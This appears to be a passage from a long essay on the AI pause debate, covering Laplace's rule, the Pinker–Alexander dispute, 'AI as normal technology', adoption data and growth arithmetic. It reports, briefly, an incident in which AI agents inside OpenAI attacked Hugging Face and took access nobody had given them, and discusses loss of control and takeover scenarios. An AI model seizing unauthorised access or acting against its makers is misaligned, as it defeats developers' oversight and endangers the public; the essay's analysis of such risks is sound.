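The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI, made a broader version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that electric light, cars, radio and the internet all set off moral panics, and that AI has set off another. He conceded that many technologies have done real harm, often the same ones that did the most good, but he thought panic keeps people from judging the harm sensibly. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar argument against the 2023 letter in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), calling its premises "sensationalistic and unrealistic". He accepted that AI had problems such as bias and job losses, but said developers were already working on them and that talk of runaway machines distracted from these problems.

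Optimists can also point out how much safer some technologies became through use. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Much of that improvement came from investigating crashes, and nobody could have listed all the faults in advance.

Restrictions also harm people, though the victims are harder to identify. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Andreessen fears that slowing AI would have a similar effect. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* quotes his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*: "We believe any deceleration of AI will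 cost lives."

These arguments mix two claims. The inductive claim is that past technologies turned out well, so AI probably will too. The procedural claim is that trial and error works better than foresight, so developers should build AI and fix what goes wrong. You can accept either without the other. For example, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still believe that people can learn to make it safe only through experience.

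### What do failed prophecies prove?

Most of Bailey's examples are about population, wildlife and oil, so they are evidence about how reliable forecasters are. Only Russell's warning concerned a technology that could kill nearly everyone by itself, and he gave a one in four chance of survival. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent would have given survival a 90 per cent chance, 3.6 times Russell's figure. Humanity's survival is therefore decent evidence against Russell's estimate, but it doesn't refute it, especially since the world came close to nuclear war more than once.

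Forecasts also fail for different reasons. Ehrlich was wrong about farming because plant breeders had already developed the high-yield wheat that would feed many of the people he expected to starve. Sometimes people prevent a disaster because they were warned. Before 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that recorded only the last two digits of the year, and people still argue about how bad the "millennium bug" would otherwise have been. Bailey's list also leaves out the many warnings that came true.

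Even if the people who warn of doom are unreliable, their bad record doesn't make doom any less likely. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast, you would be right to stop trusting it, but you would still have to check the kitchen for a fire. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

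Andrew Doyle, a writer who takes the AI warnings seriously, thinks past forecasts of doom have left people so jaded that they instinctively dismiss warnings about AI. He gives the example of an ecology professor who predicted that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Public fear may also have little to do with the size of the danger. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, describes the fear of AI as ready-made by science fiction, while a writer in Prospect thinks losing control of a superintelligence is so abstract that people can barely imagine it.

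### Laplace's rule and the choice of reference class

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that can put a number on the inductive claim. Assume that every new technology has the same unknown chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that before looking at any evidence you consider every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The chance of *n* technologies in a row causing no catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of successes makes low values of *p* more plausible. Averaging *p* with those weights gives the chance that the next technology brings a catastrophe:

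∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

After 100 harmless technologies, this comes to 1/102, or just under 1 per cent. That is low, but whether it is low enough depends on how much would be lost by delaying. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next 100 technologies will all be harmless is 101/201, so even after a perfect record of 100, there is about a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the next 100.

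An optimist can fairly object that, with no evidence at all, the rule gives the first technology a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is absurd for something like the wheel. Someone who started at 1 per cent, with as much confidence as if they had already seen 98 successes, would estimate 0.5 per cent after 100 more. That is half the rule's estimate, but still a small change.

The assumption that every technology carries the same risk is a bigger problem, because a bicycle and a hydrogen bomb plainly don't. The result therefore depends largely on which past cases we judge to resemble AI, a group statisticians call the reference class.

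| Reference class for AI | Past cases without a catastrophe | Laplace's estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions of any importance | 10,000 (a guess) | 0.01% |
| Technologies that transformed the whole economy, such as writing, steam power and electricity | 24 | 3.8% |
| Technologies that could plausibly kill most of humanity, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens | 2 | 25% |
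| Machines that can out-plan people at nearly everything | 0 | 50% |

The figure of 24 comes from the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. The last row contains no evidence, only the 50 per cent that the rule starts with. Concluding from the first row that superintelligence has a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe would be as silly as concluding from the last row that it has an even chance.

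Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, recalls wondering in 2023 whether AI was "a new thing under the sun" or fitted the pattern of earlier technologies (in his essay *2023*, subtitled "Why I am Not a Doomer"). It is possible to estimate the risk without being certain of the answer. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that AI is an ordinary technology with a 1 per cent risk, but see a 10 per cent chance that it is a much more dangerous kind with a 20 per cent risk. Their overall estimate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9 per cent. Even if ordinary technologies carried no risk at all, it would still be 2 per cent. To lower it further, an optimist would need to show that AI is ordinary, which a longer list of harmless inventions can't do.

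Another difficulty is that nobody survives to record an extinction. If 1,000 planets each developed 100 technologies, and each technology had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, about 366 planets would survive. Historians there would find no extinctions in their records, just like historians on planets where technology was harmless. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence. One reply is that our survival still favours the safer hypothesis, since 1,000 planets with harmless technology would all have historians, while only about 366 of the dangerous ones would. The difficulty is at least a good reason to study near misses, which people survive to record.

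### "This time is different"

Advocates of a pause, such as Elmore and De Simone in their essay for PauseAI US, say that optimists lump unlike technologies together and look back only at the ones that succeeded. Optimists can fairly reply that people called every feared technology different at the time, and were usually right. Trains were faster than any earlier vehicle, and radio was the first invention to bring strangers' voices into the living room. Since differences are easy to find, advocates have to show that AI's differences make it more dangerous.

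The record of past technologies is a weaker answer to fears of extinction, because these fears are fairly new. People once feared for their jobs and their health, but hardly anyone thought the railway would cause human extinction. An article in Palladium looked for popular predictions from the early Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation, and found none. The closest case from the late nineteenth century was a worry among intellectuals that industrial society would collapse when the coal ran out.

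Palladium's list of modern technological apocalypses has only four entries before AI: nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming. If all four were false alarms, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next fear is justified at 1/6, or about 17 per cent. Counting all four as false alarms favours the optimists, because the dangers from nuclear weapons and global warming remain. The people who said nuclear weapons were different from earlier technologies were also correct.

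### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quarrelled publicly over this question in the autumn of 2026. Pinker had been sceptical of AI doom in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about how much human life has improved. In 2023 he complained that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from the history of technology, among other subjects, in a passage reprinted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023)).

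According to the notes for Liron Shapira's podcast, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September, with $5,000 against $1,000 at stake. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport. He praised Alexander's integrity but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous".

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander first addressed Pinker's argument that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to superintelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3 and that its successors will be more intelligent still. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one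 general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He added that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "big" can mean several things.

He then used the argument from failed forecasts against Pinker. In 2022 both men took part in a discussion about whether language models would keep improving as they grew. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, recalled that Pinker and his allies were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making mistakes like this, and they did.

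Alexander clearly had the better argument in that exchange. But his argument is also inductive, with generations of AI models as its reference class. Each of the four generations from GPT-3 to GPT-6 improved on the one before, so Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next will also be better. We can't infer from this whether a better model would try to harm anybody. The cruise ship example also doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments, since a very intelligent system would still have to wait for the results.

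IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander also wants better safety research, but he would add an international agreement to slow AI down.

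In November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker remarked that 2027, which the authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. The remark is slightly unfair, because the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the forecast's schedule but won't settle whether the scenario could happen.

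Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode with Pinker as its guest, came out a few days after his essay and was billed as examining where such precise-sounding estimates come from. That's a fair question, but an estimate of nearly zero needs a source too. People can't get either number from the history of technology until they agree on a reference class for AI.

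### When does trial and error work?

The optimists' argument against requiring confidence in advance is stronger, because people are bad at predicting the future. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. Bailey objects that this would take "nearly perfect foresight". In an earlier article he noted that hopeful forecasts fail too, such as those of Moon colonies in the 1970s and of nuclear power generating most of the world's electricity (Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*). Those failures should also make optimists careful with their own predictions, including Andreessen's that slowing AI development will lead to deaths.

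Trial and error works well when a failure is quick, visible and small, and when somebody has both the power and a reason to fix it. Air crashes meet these conditions fairly well, but leaded petrol did not. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning in 1924. The next year doctors warned a government conference that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public, but sales went ahead. The harm was gradual and hard to trace to any one car, and for decades the industry paid for much of the research into whether leaded petrol was harmful. The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

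Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which solved an earlier safety problem by replacing the toxic and flammable gases in early refrigerators. But in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Because CFCs last for decades in the air, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until about 2066. Molina and Rowland predicted the danger long before anyone learned of it through trial and error, but most governments didn't act until the hole was reported.

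Humanity survived both mistakes, so neither counts against the inductive claim if "catastrophe" means extinction. But they show that correcting a mistake can take a century even when the danger is easy to explain and the fix is known.

Trial and error doesn't work when a failure can't be undone. Suppose each test of a new machine has a 10 per cent chance of an accident. Engineers who run ten tests can expect about one accident, and they will probably learn something from it. If any accident would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten tests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The survivors would know only that nothing had gone wrong, and they would have learned much less about how to improve the machine than engineers learn from an accident they survive.

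The obvious solution is to practise on less dangerous systems. Bailey quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that the company would deploy less powerful versions of its technology to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Bailey treats this as ordinary trial and error, but Altman was also acknowledging that such scenarios might exist. His plan depends on people learning enough from weaker systems, which Yudkowsky doubts. It also requires developers to notice early failures and act on them, and OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

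Robin Hanson, whom Bailey also quotes, asked in 2023 why anyone should design controls for AI "before we know much about those failure modes". The question was reasonable when GPT-4 was the newest model, but by the end of 2026 developers had learned much more about how AI fails from the Hugging Face attack. By Hanson's reasoning, there is now more to regulate, though he could still argue that isolating tests better would be enough.

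## Is AI a normal technology that society will absorb slowly?

People have more chances to correct a technology if it spreads slowly, because they can find its faults while few people depend on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, and they are expanding it into a book planned for 2027.

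Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both changed nearly everything but took decades to do it, and people stayed in charge. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says "we're not AI skeptics" and counts threats to humanity's existence among the "valid things to worry about". People with very different views of AI still object to the word "normal". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, and the group behind the forecast *AI 2027* titled its reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

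### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think people misjudge the speed of AI because they treat invention, application and adoption as one process. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Adoption starts when a few people make simple apps with that editor, but whole industries can take decades to reorganise around the product. The example of simple apps comes from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

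Invention is the fastest of the three. The cost of computing slows it, as does researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might remove these limits by improving its own methods. But they say their argument would still hold, because a better method changes little until somebody has built a product on it and other people have learned to use it. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on how strong a new model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they called it "strange" that readers came round to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5.

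Applications take longer because they have to be reliable. By playing against itself, AlphaZero learned within hours to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but that took more than two decades because driving errors can kill people and developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Good test results can also mislead. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

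Adoption is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. People have also been slow to take up newer AI models, though on a smaller scale. About a year after models that reason step by step came out, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users used one on a given day, according to figures from Sam Altman cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly.

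### Harm without superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor do not share Andreessen's optimism about technology. They expect AI to do the kind of harm that the Industrial Revolution did when it crowded people into cities and brutal workplaces. The harms they list include mass surveillance, discrimination, inequality, the decline of the free press and heavy job losses in particular occupations. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these dangers matter more than extinction because they come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

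Narayanan and Kapoor also don't trust companies to fix the problems unprompted. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms competed by cutting corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. With self-driving cars, the market and regulators worked together fairly well: Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They worked less well with social media, partly because it is much harder to trace a harm to a recommendation algorithm than to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others social media, so they want different rules for different sectors.

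They deny only that AI is an exception among technologies. They don't fit neatly on either side of the pause debate, because they compare AI to other technologies, as the optimists do, but share many of the pause campaigners' complaints about AI companies.

### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term nonproliferation for policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They object that restrictions on a model will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones, because a request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. They also argue that enforcement would have to become harsher every year, since the methods for building AI are widely known and keep getting cheaper. Finally, they argue that if safety depends on a few companies guarding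 their models, one leak could defeat the whole policy.

"AI as Normal Technology" favours investing in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand a shock and recover from it, over restricting AI. Email filters and safer browsers help protect against fraud, while screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials help protect against engineered viruses. The paper's main precedent is automated software for finding security flaws, which has worked on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download it, including criminals, but it became mainly a defensive tool because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

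The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI is a normal technology in its effect on jobs, but not in its danger. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concluded that AI isn't normal, partly because even developers don't know what abilities a new model will have. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May, replied to him. It defines an intervention as extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of government. It argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. By this test, the Sanders–Casar bill is extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it.

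Narayanan and Kapoor's best practical argument is that rivals can match a leading model within months, so restricting it gains very little time. This is a strong objection to restraining one company or country, but a much weaker one to a halt that binds everyone, because rivals catch up only if they are allowed to keep training. They would reply that nobody could enforce such a halt, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues think specialised chips are such a bottleneck, and designed their treaty around them.

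The May essay also concedes that the AI transition probably won't be "smooth by default" and that schools, hospitals and power grids will probably be at real risk from cyberattacks. It concedes too that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, and warns that the government may be forced into cruder measures if it doesn't improve. A fair comparison is therefore between the pause a government could actually enforce and the resilience it would actually build, both of which may fall well short of what was planned.

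### What the adoption figures show

Narayanan and Kapoor named the adoption rate as a key number to watch, and there is now some data on it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. The unweighted share was between 17 and 20 per cent from December to May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July it was about 22 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

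The same survey's older, much lower figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). That wording left out firms that used AI only for marketing or accounts.

The share rose 4 points in eight months. If it keeps rising by the same number of points each month, it will reach 50 per cent in 2031, or in 2029 if it keeps growing by the same proportion. That is quick compared with electricity, but the survey counts a firm that uses AI to draft advertisements the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI. Surveys of individuals have a similar problem. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of people using generative AI for work at about 41 per cent in November 2025. In August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI for any purpose, it took up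 at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

The most informative study is about programmers, who took up AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the cumulative rise to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers produced only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and people's total use of apps didn't rise.

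Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. To see what this implies, suppose both kinds of effort start at 1 and matter equally, and human effort stays at 1 while AI effort rises to *A*. Output is then

(½*A*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where the −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If *A* is 2.8, a rise of 180 per cent, output goes up by only 24 per cent. Even with unlimited AI effort it would never rise by more than 26 per cent, because people would still have to decide what to build, check it and release it.

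The equal weights are an assumption, but the calculation shows why enormous gains on one task can almost vanish by the end of the process. The ceiling exists only while people do the other half of the work, so it would disappear if AI could also test, judge and release the software it writes.

### Loss of control inside a developer

All these figures describe AI's customers. The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the most dangerous user of a new model may be the company that made it. A developer can use a model in its own research the day training ends, without waiting for regulatory approval or for hospitals and factories to adapt. If people lost control of the model there, it would not matter how few other companies used AI. The attack on Hugging Face started inside OpenAI, during one of its own tests.

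*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not a normal technology. Its author still thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because if AI is abnormal, it is more urgent not to slow down one's own defences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their May essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about human attackers, but the same is true of an AI system that acts against its makers.

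"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a capable system isn't dangerous until it has power, and that people decide how much power to give it. Its example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. The paper treats deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can manage by examining the model, monitoring it with other AI systems and giving it access only to what it needs. It also argues that, outside the company developing the AI, the defences that stop human hackers would hinder a rogue system.

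The Hugging Face agents are a problem for this answer because they took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, recommend tighter limits on access. A leading developer failed to apply ordinary precautions, which should worry anyone relying on them, but the incident doesn't show that the precautions can't work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032 when they assessed it early in 2025. Further measurements ruled out an impact. But AI researchers learn about advanced systems partly by building them, which could increase the risk, whereas measuring an asteroid doesn't make it more likely to hit Earth.

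A rule on how AI companies use AI internally would fill part of the gap, and it need not be a pause. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep people in control of how AI companies develop new models. The writer also worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead governments to ban harmless uses of AI in research. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such a rule by treating the developer as another organisation that deploys AI. They see less urgency, though, and in August published an essay entitled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

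### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the next two years

The urgency of the problem depends on whether progress inside AI companies could speed up further progress. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). The modern version is the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and perhaps make ten years of progress in six months.

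Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. He thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all of AI research in 2027, and that people will then probably lose control unless governments or companies slow development down a lot. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

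Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on a lot. Both think society needs a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary. People with different forecasts can still support the same action. Suppose that preparing a treaty would do 1 unit of harm and would prevent 100 if the explosion came. It would be worth doing at any probability above 1 per cent, so both men should want it. If a pause did 35 units of harm and prevented the same 100, it would be worth doing only above 35 per cent, and they would disagree. These numbers are invented, but Erdil does think it is too early to pause. The two also disagree about how well AI systems would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and whether it matters that today's systems mostly seem nice.

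The gap between them could also close quickly. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60 per cent, with 50 of those points falling in 2027. If that year passes without an explosion, his estimate for 2028 should drop to 20 per cent (10 of the remaining 50 points), which is Erdil's figure today.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no sound basis for putting a probability on AI catastrophe. They instead recommend policies that would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, international cooperation and more openness from developers. Kokotajlo could support all of these, but he would find it hard to support their wish to make powerful models widely available, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course, though that would be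 difficult because nobody can recall published weights.

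## Can one favour technology in general and make an exception for AI?

Many people who want governments to stop frontier AI would like more of almost every other technology. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, wrote in 2023 that he wanted much more housing, solar power and science, and far fewer officials with the power to block them. Eliezer Yudkowsky hopes biotechnology will make people more intelligent, so they can solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

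Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a milder version in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Opponents of technology see safety behind us and disaster ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind us and a bright future ahead. Buterin agrees with accelerationists about the danger behind us, but thinks only some of the possible futures are good. He thinks AI is fundamentally different from other inventions and deserves unusual caution. He has since suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

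Sanders doesn't belong in this group, because AI is not the only technology he makes an exception for. As a presidential candidate, he also wanted to stop renewing the licences of American nuclear plants.

### A rule that covers AI but not the printing press

Shortly after the 2023 letter, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, asked its signatories whether their reasons would also have stopped the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet. Nobody knew what those inventions would lead to, so "we don't know the consequences" can't be the reason for making an exception of AI. Aaronson added that one major human tragedy caused by generative AI might be enough for him to support a pause. By late 2026, in *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, a collection of his blog posts, he had concluded that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing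 civilisation in our lifetimes, though someone can hold that view and still oppose a pause.

Scott Alexander's March 2023 essay *Kelly Bets On Civilization* had proposed a rule that passes Aaronson's test. If ten technologies are like nuclear power and each has an even chance of going well, about five succeed and the others cause accidents, but nearly everyone survives to enjoy the successes. If ten technologies are like AI and have the same odds, everyone dies unless all ten go well, and the chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

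The title refers to a rule for gamblers that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose you have a 75 per cent chance of doubling whatever you stake, and otherwise lose it. Staking all your money ten times in a row multiplies it by about 58 on average, but you have a 94 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. For this bet, Kelly's rule is to stake half your money each time. Your money then grows by about 14 per cent a round in the long run, and no single loss ruins you. Most technologies put only part of what we have at stake, so a society can survive losing some of those bets. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, building one would put all of humanity at stake, with no option to bet less.

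Alexander's rule would also cover other things, such as a virus engineered to kill everyone, and Mowshowitz would also restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous. The exception therefore applies to a short list of technologies that could cause a total catastrophe, rather than to AI alone, which makes the stance easier to defend. The argument still depends on AI belonging on that list, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it does.

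The rule also doesn't justify a permanent ban, because a society that never builds AI can still be destroyed by a pandemic or a war. Alexander says it would be "pretty depressing" if the world never tried to create AI and died of something else a century or two later.

### Does politics have only one dial?

Some optimists may accept the exception in theory but doubt that governments could keep it narrow. Mowshowitz suggested this to explain why Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen had written what he considered surprisingly poor replies to warnings about AI. On his theory, they believe that politics has a single dial for progress, so a warning about AI also turns it down for housing, energy and medicine, however carefully the author limits the warning.

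Cowen had reasoned similarly during the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups of volunteers infect themselves and then isolate. Cowen objected that governments can send the public only very blunt messages, so allowing a few volunteers to do this would in practice mean letting the virus spread.

Mowshowitz thinks it is partly true that a society can only speed up or slow down technology as a whole. If that were the only choice, he would speed it up, even though this would also speed up AI, because he thinks a more prosperous and hopeful society would make better decisions, including about AI. One of his readers pointed out that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology in general. That is strong evidence against the theory, although Germany's closure of its nuclear plants shows that governments can restrain the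 wrong technology.

The political worry partly remains, because a pause campaign that relied on people who dislike data centres for their noise and their effect on electricity bills could end up opposing much more than frontier AI.

### Barnett's comparison with electricity in 1880

Matthew Barnett argues that the exception will become harder to defend as AI improves. He wrote "AI risks are not fundamentally unique", the forum post that compares human extinction with the fate of hunter-gatherer cultures. He co-founded Mechanize, which works on automating labour, and acknowledges that he stands to profit from his views. He says he held them before he had any plan to start an AI company, and points to comments dating back to at least 2023.

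The economic half of his argument has four steps:

1. AI that can do people's jobs would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast.
2. AI would then be responsible for most new inventions and most improvements in living standards.
3. A government that stopped AI would therefore stop nearly all technological progress.
4. So a person who wants to stop AI can't claim to favour technology in general.

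He compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it.

The last step doesn't follow, because an exception can require a large sacrifice and still be consistent. Someone who refuses to board a plane that has failed its inspection can still love travelling, even if she gives up more because that plane is the only way off the island. If Barnett is right about growth, advocates of a pause have to admit they are asking for a very large sacrifice. They can still favour technology in general, provided the danger is their reason for refusing AI.

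The comparison with electricity is also a much better argument against a ban, or a pause that nobody can end, than against a temporary pause. Factories took about four decades after 1880 to gain much from electric power. A ban on electricity lasting to the present day would have been a disaster. A five-year halt would probably have delayed those gains by up to five years, while railways, steel and medicine went on improving.

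### How much faster could the economy grow?

The first step needs more than machines replacing workers. In a standard growth model, output depends on capital (machines, buildings and software) and on labour. A common approximation is that output varies with the cube root of capital. If capital doubles while the workforce stays the same, output then rises by only about 26 per cent, because the extra machines have nobody to operate them. If machines can do all the work, they operate themselves, and doubling them doubles output.

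The economy then grows as fast as its stock of machines:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy has 300 units of capital and produces 100 units a year. People save and invest 25 per cent of that output, which adds 25 units of capital. Over the same year, 5 per cent of the existing capital, or 15 units, wears out. Capital rises from 300 to 310, so growth is about 3 per cent a year.

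The world economy grows at 2 to 3 per cent, so on these numbers replacing every worker would hardly change the growth rate. Growth of 20 per cent would require output per unit of capital to triple, which might happen if machine labour became much cheaper. For example, a machine that costs $150,000 and does $50,000 worth of work a year produces a third of its price each year. If its price fell to $50,000, it would produce its full price.

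| Case | Saving rate | Yearly output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace all workers, at today's cost | 25% | 1/3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| People save twice as much | 50% | 1/3 | 5% | 11.7% |
| Machine labour costs a third as much | 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| The same, but machines wear out in about five years | 25% | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Machine labour costs about a fifth as much, and machines wear out in about five years | 25% | 1.6 | 20% | 20% |

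The faster depreciation is realistic, because chips and robots don't last as long as office buildings. It raises the bar for explosive growth considerably.

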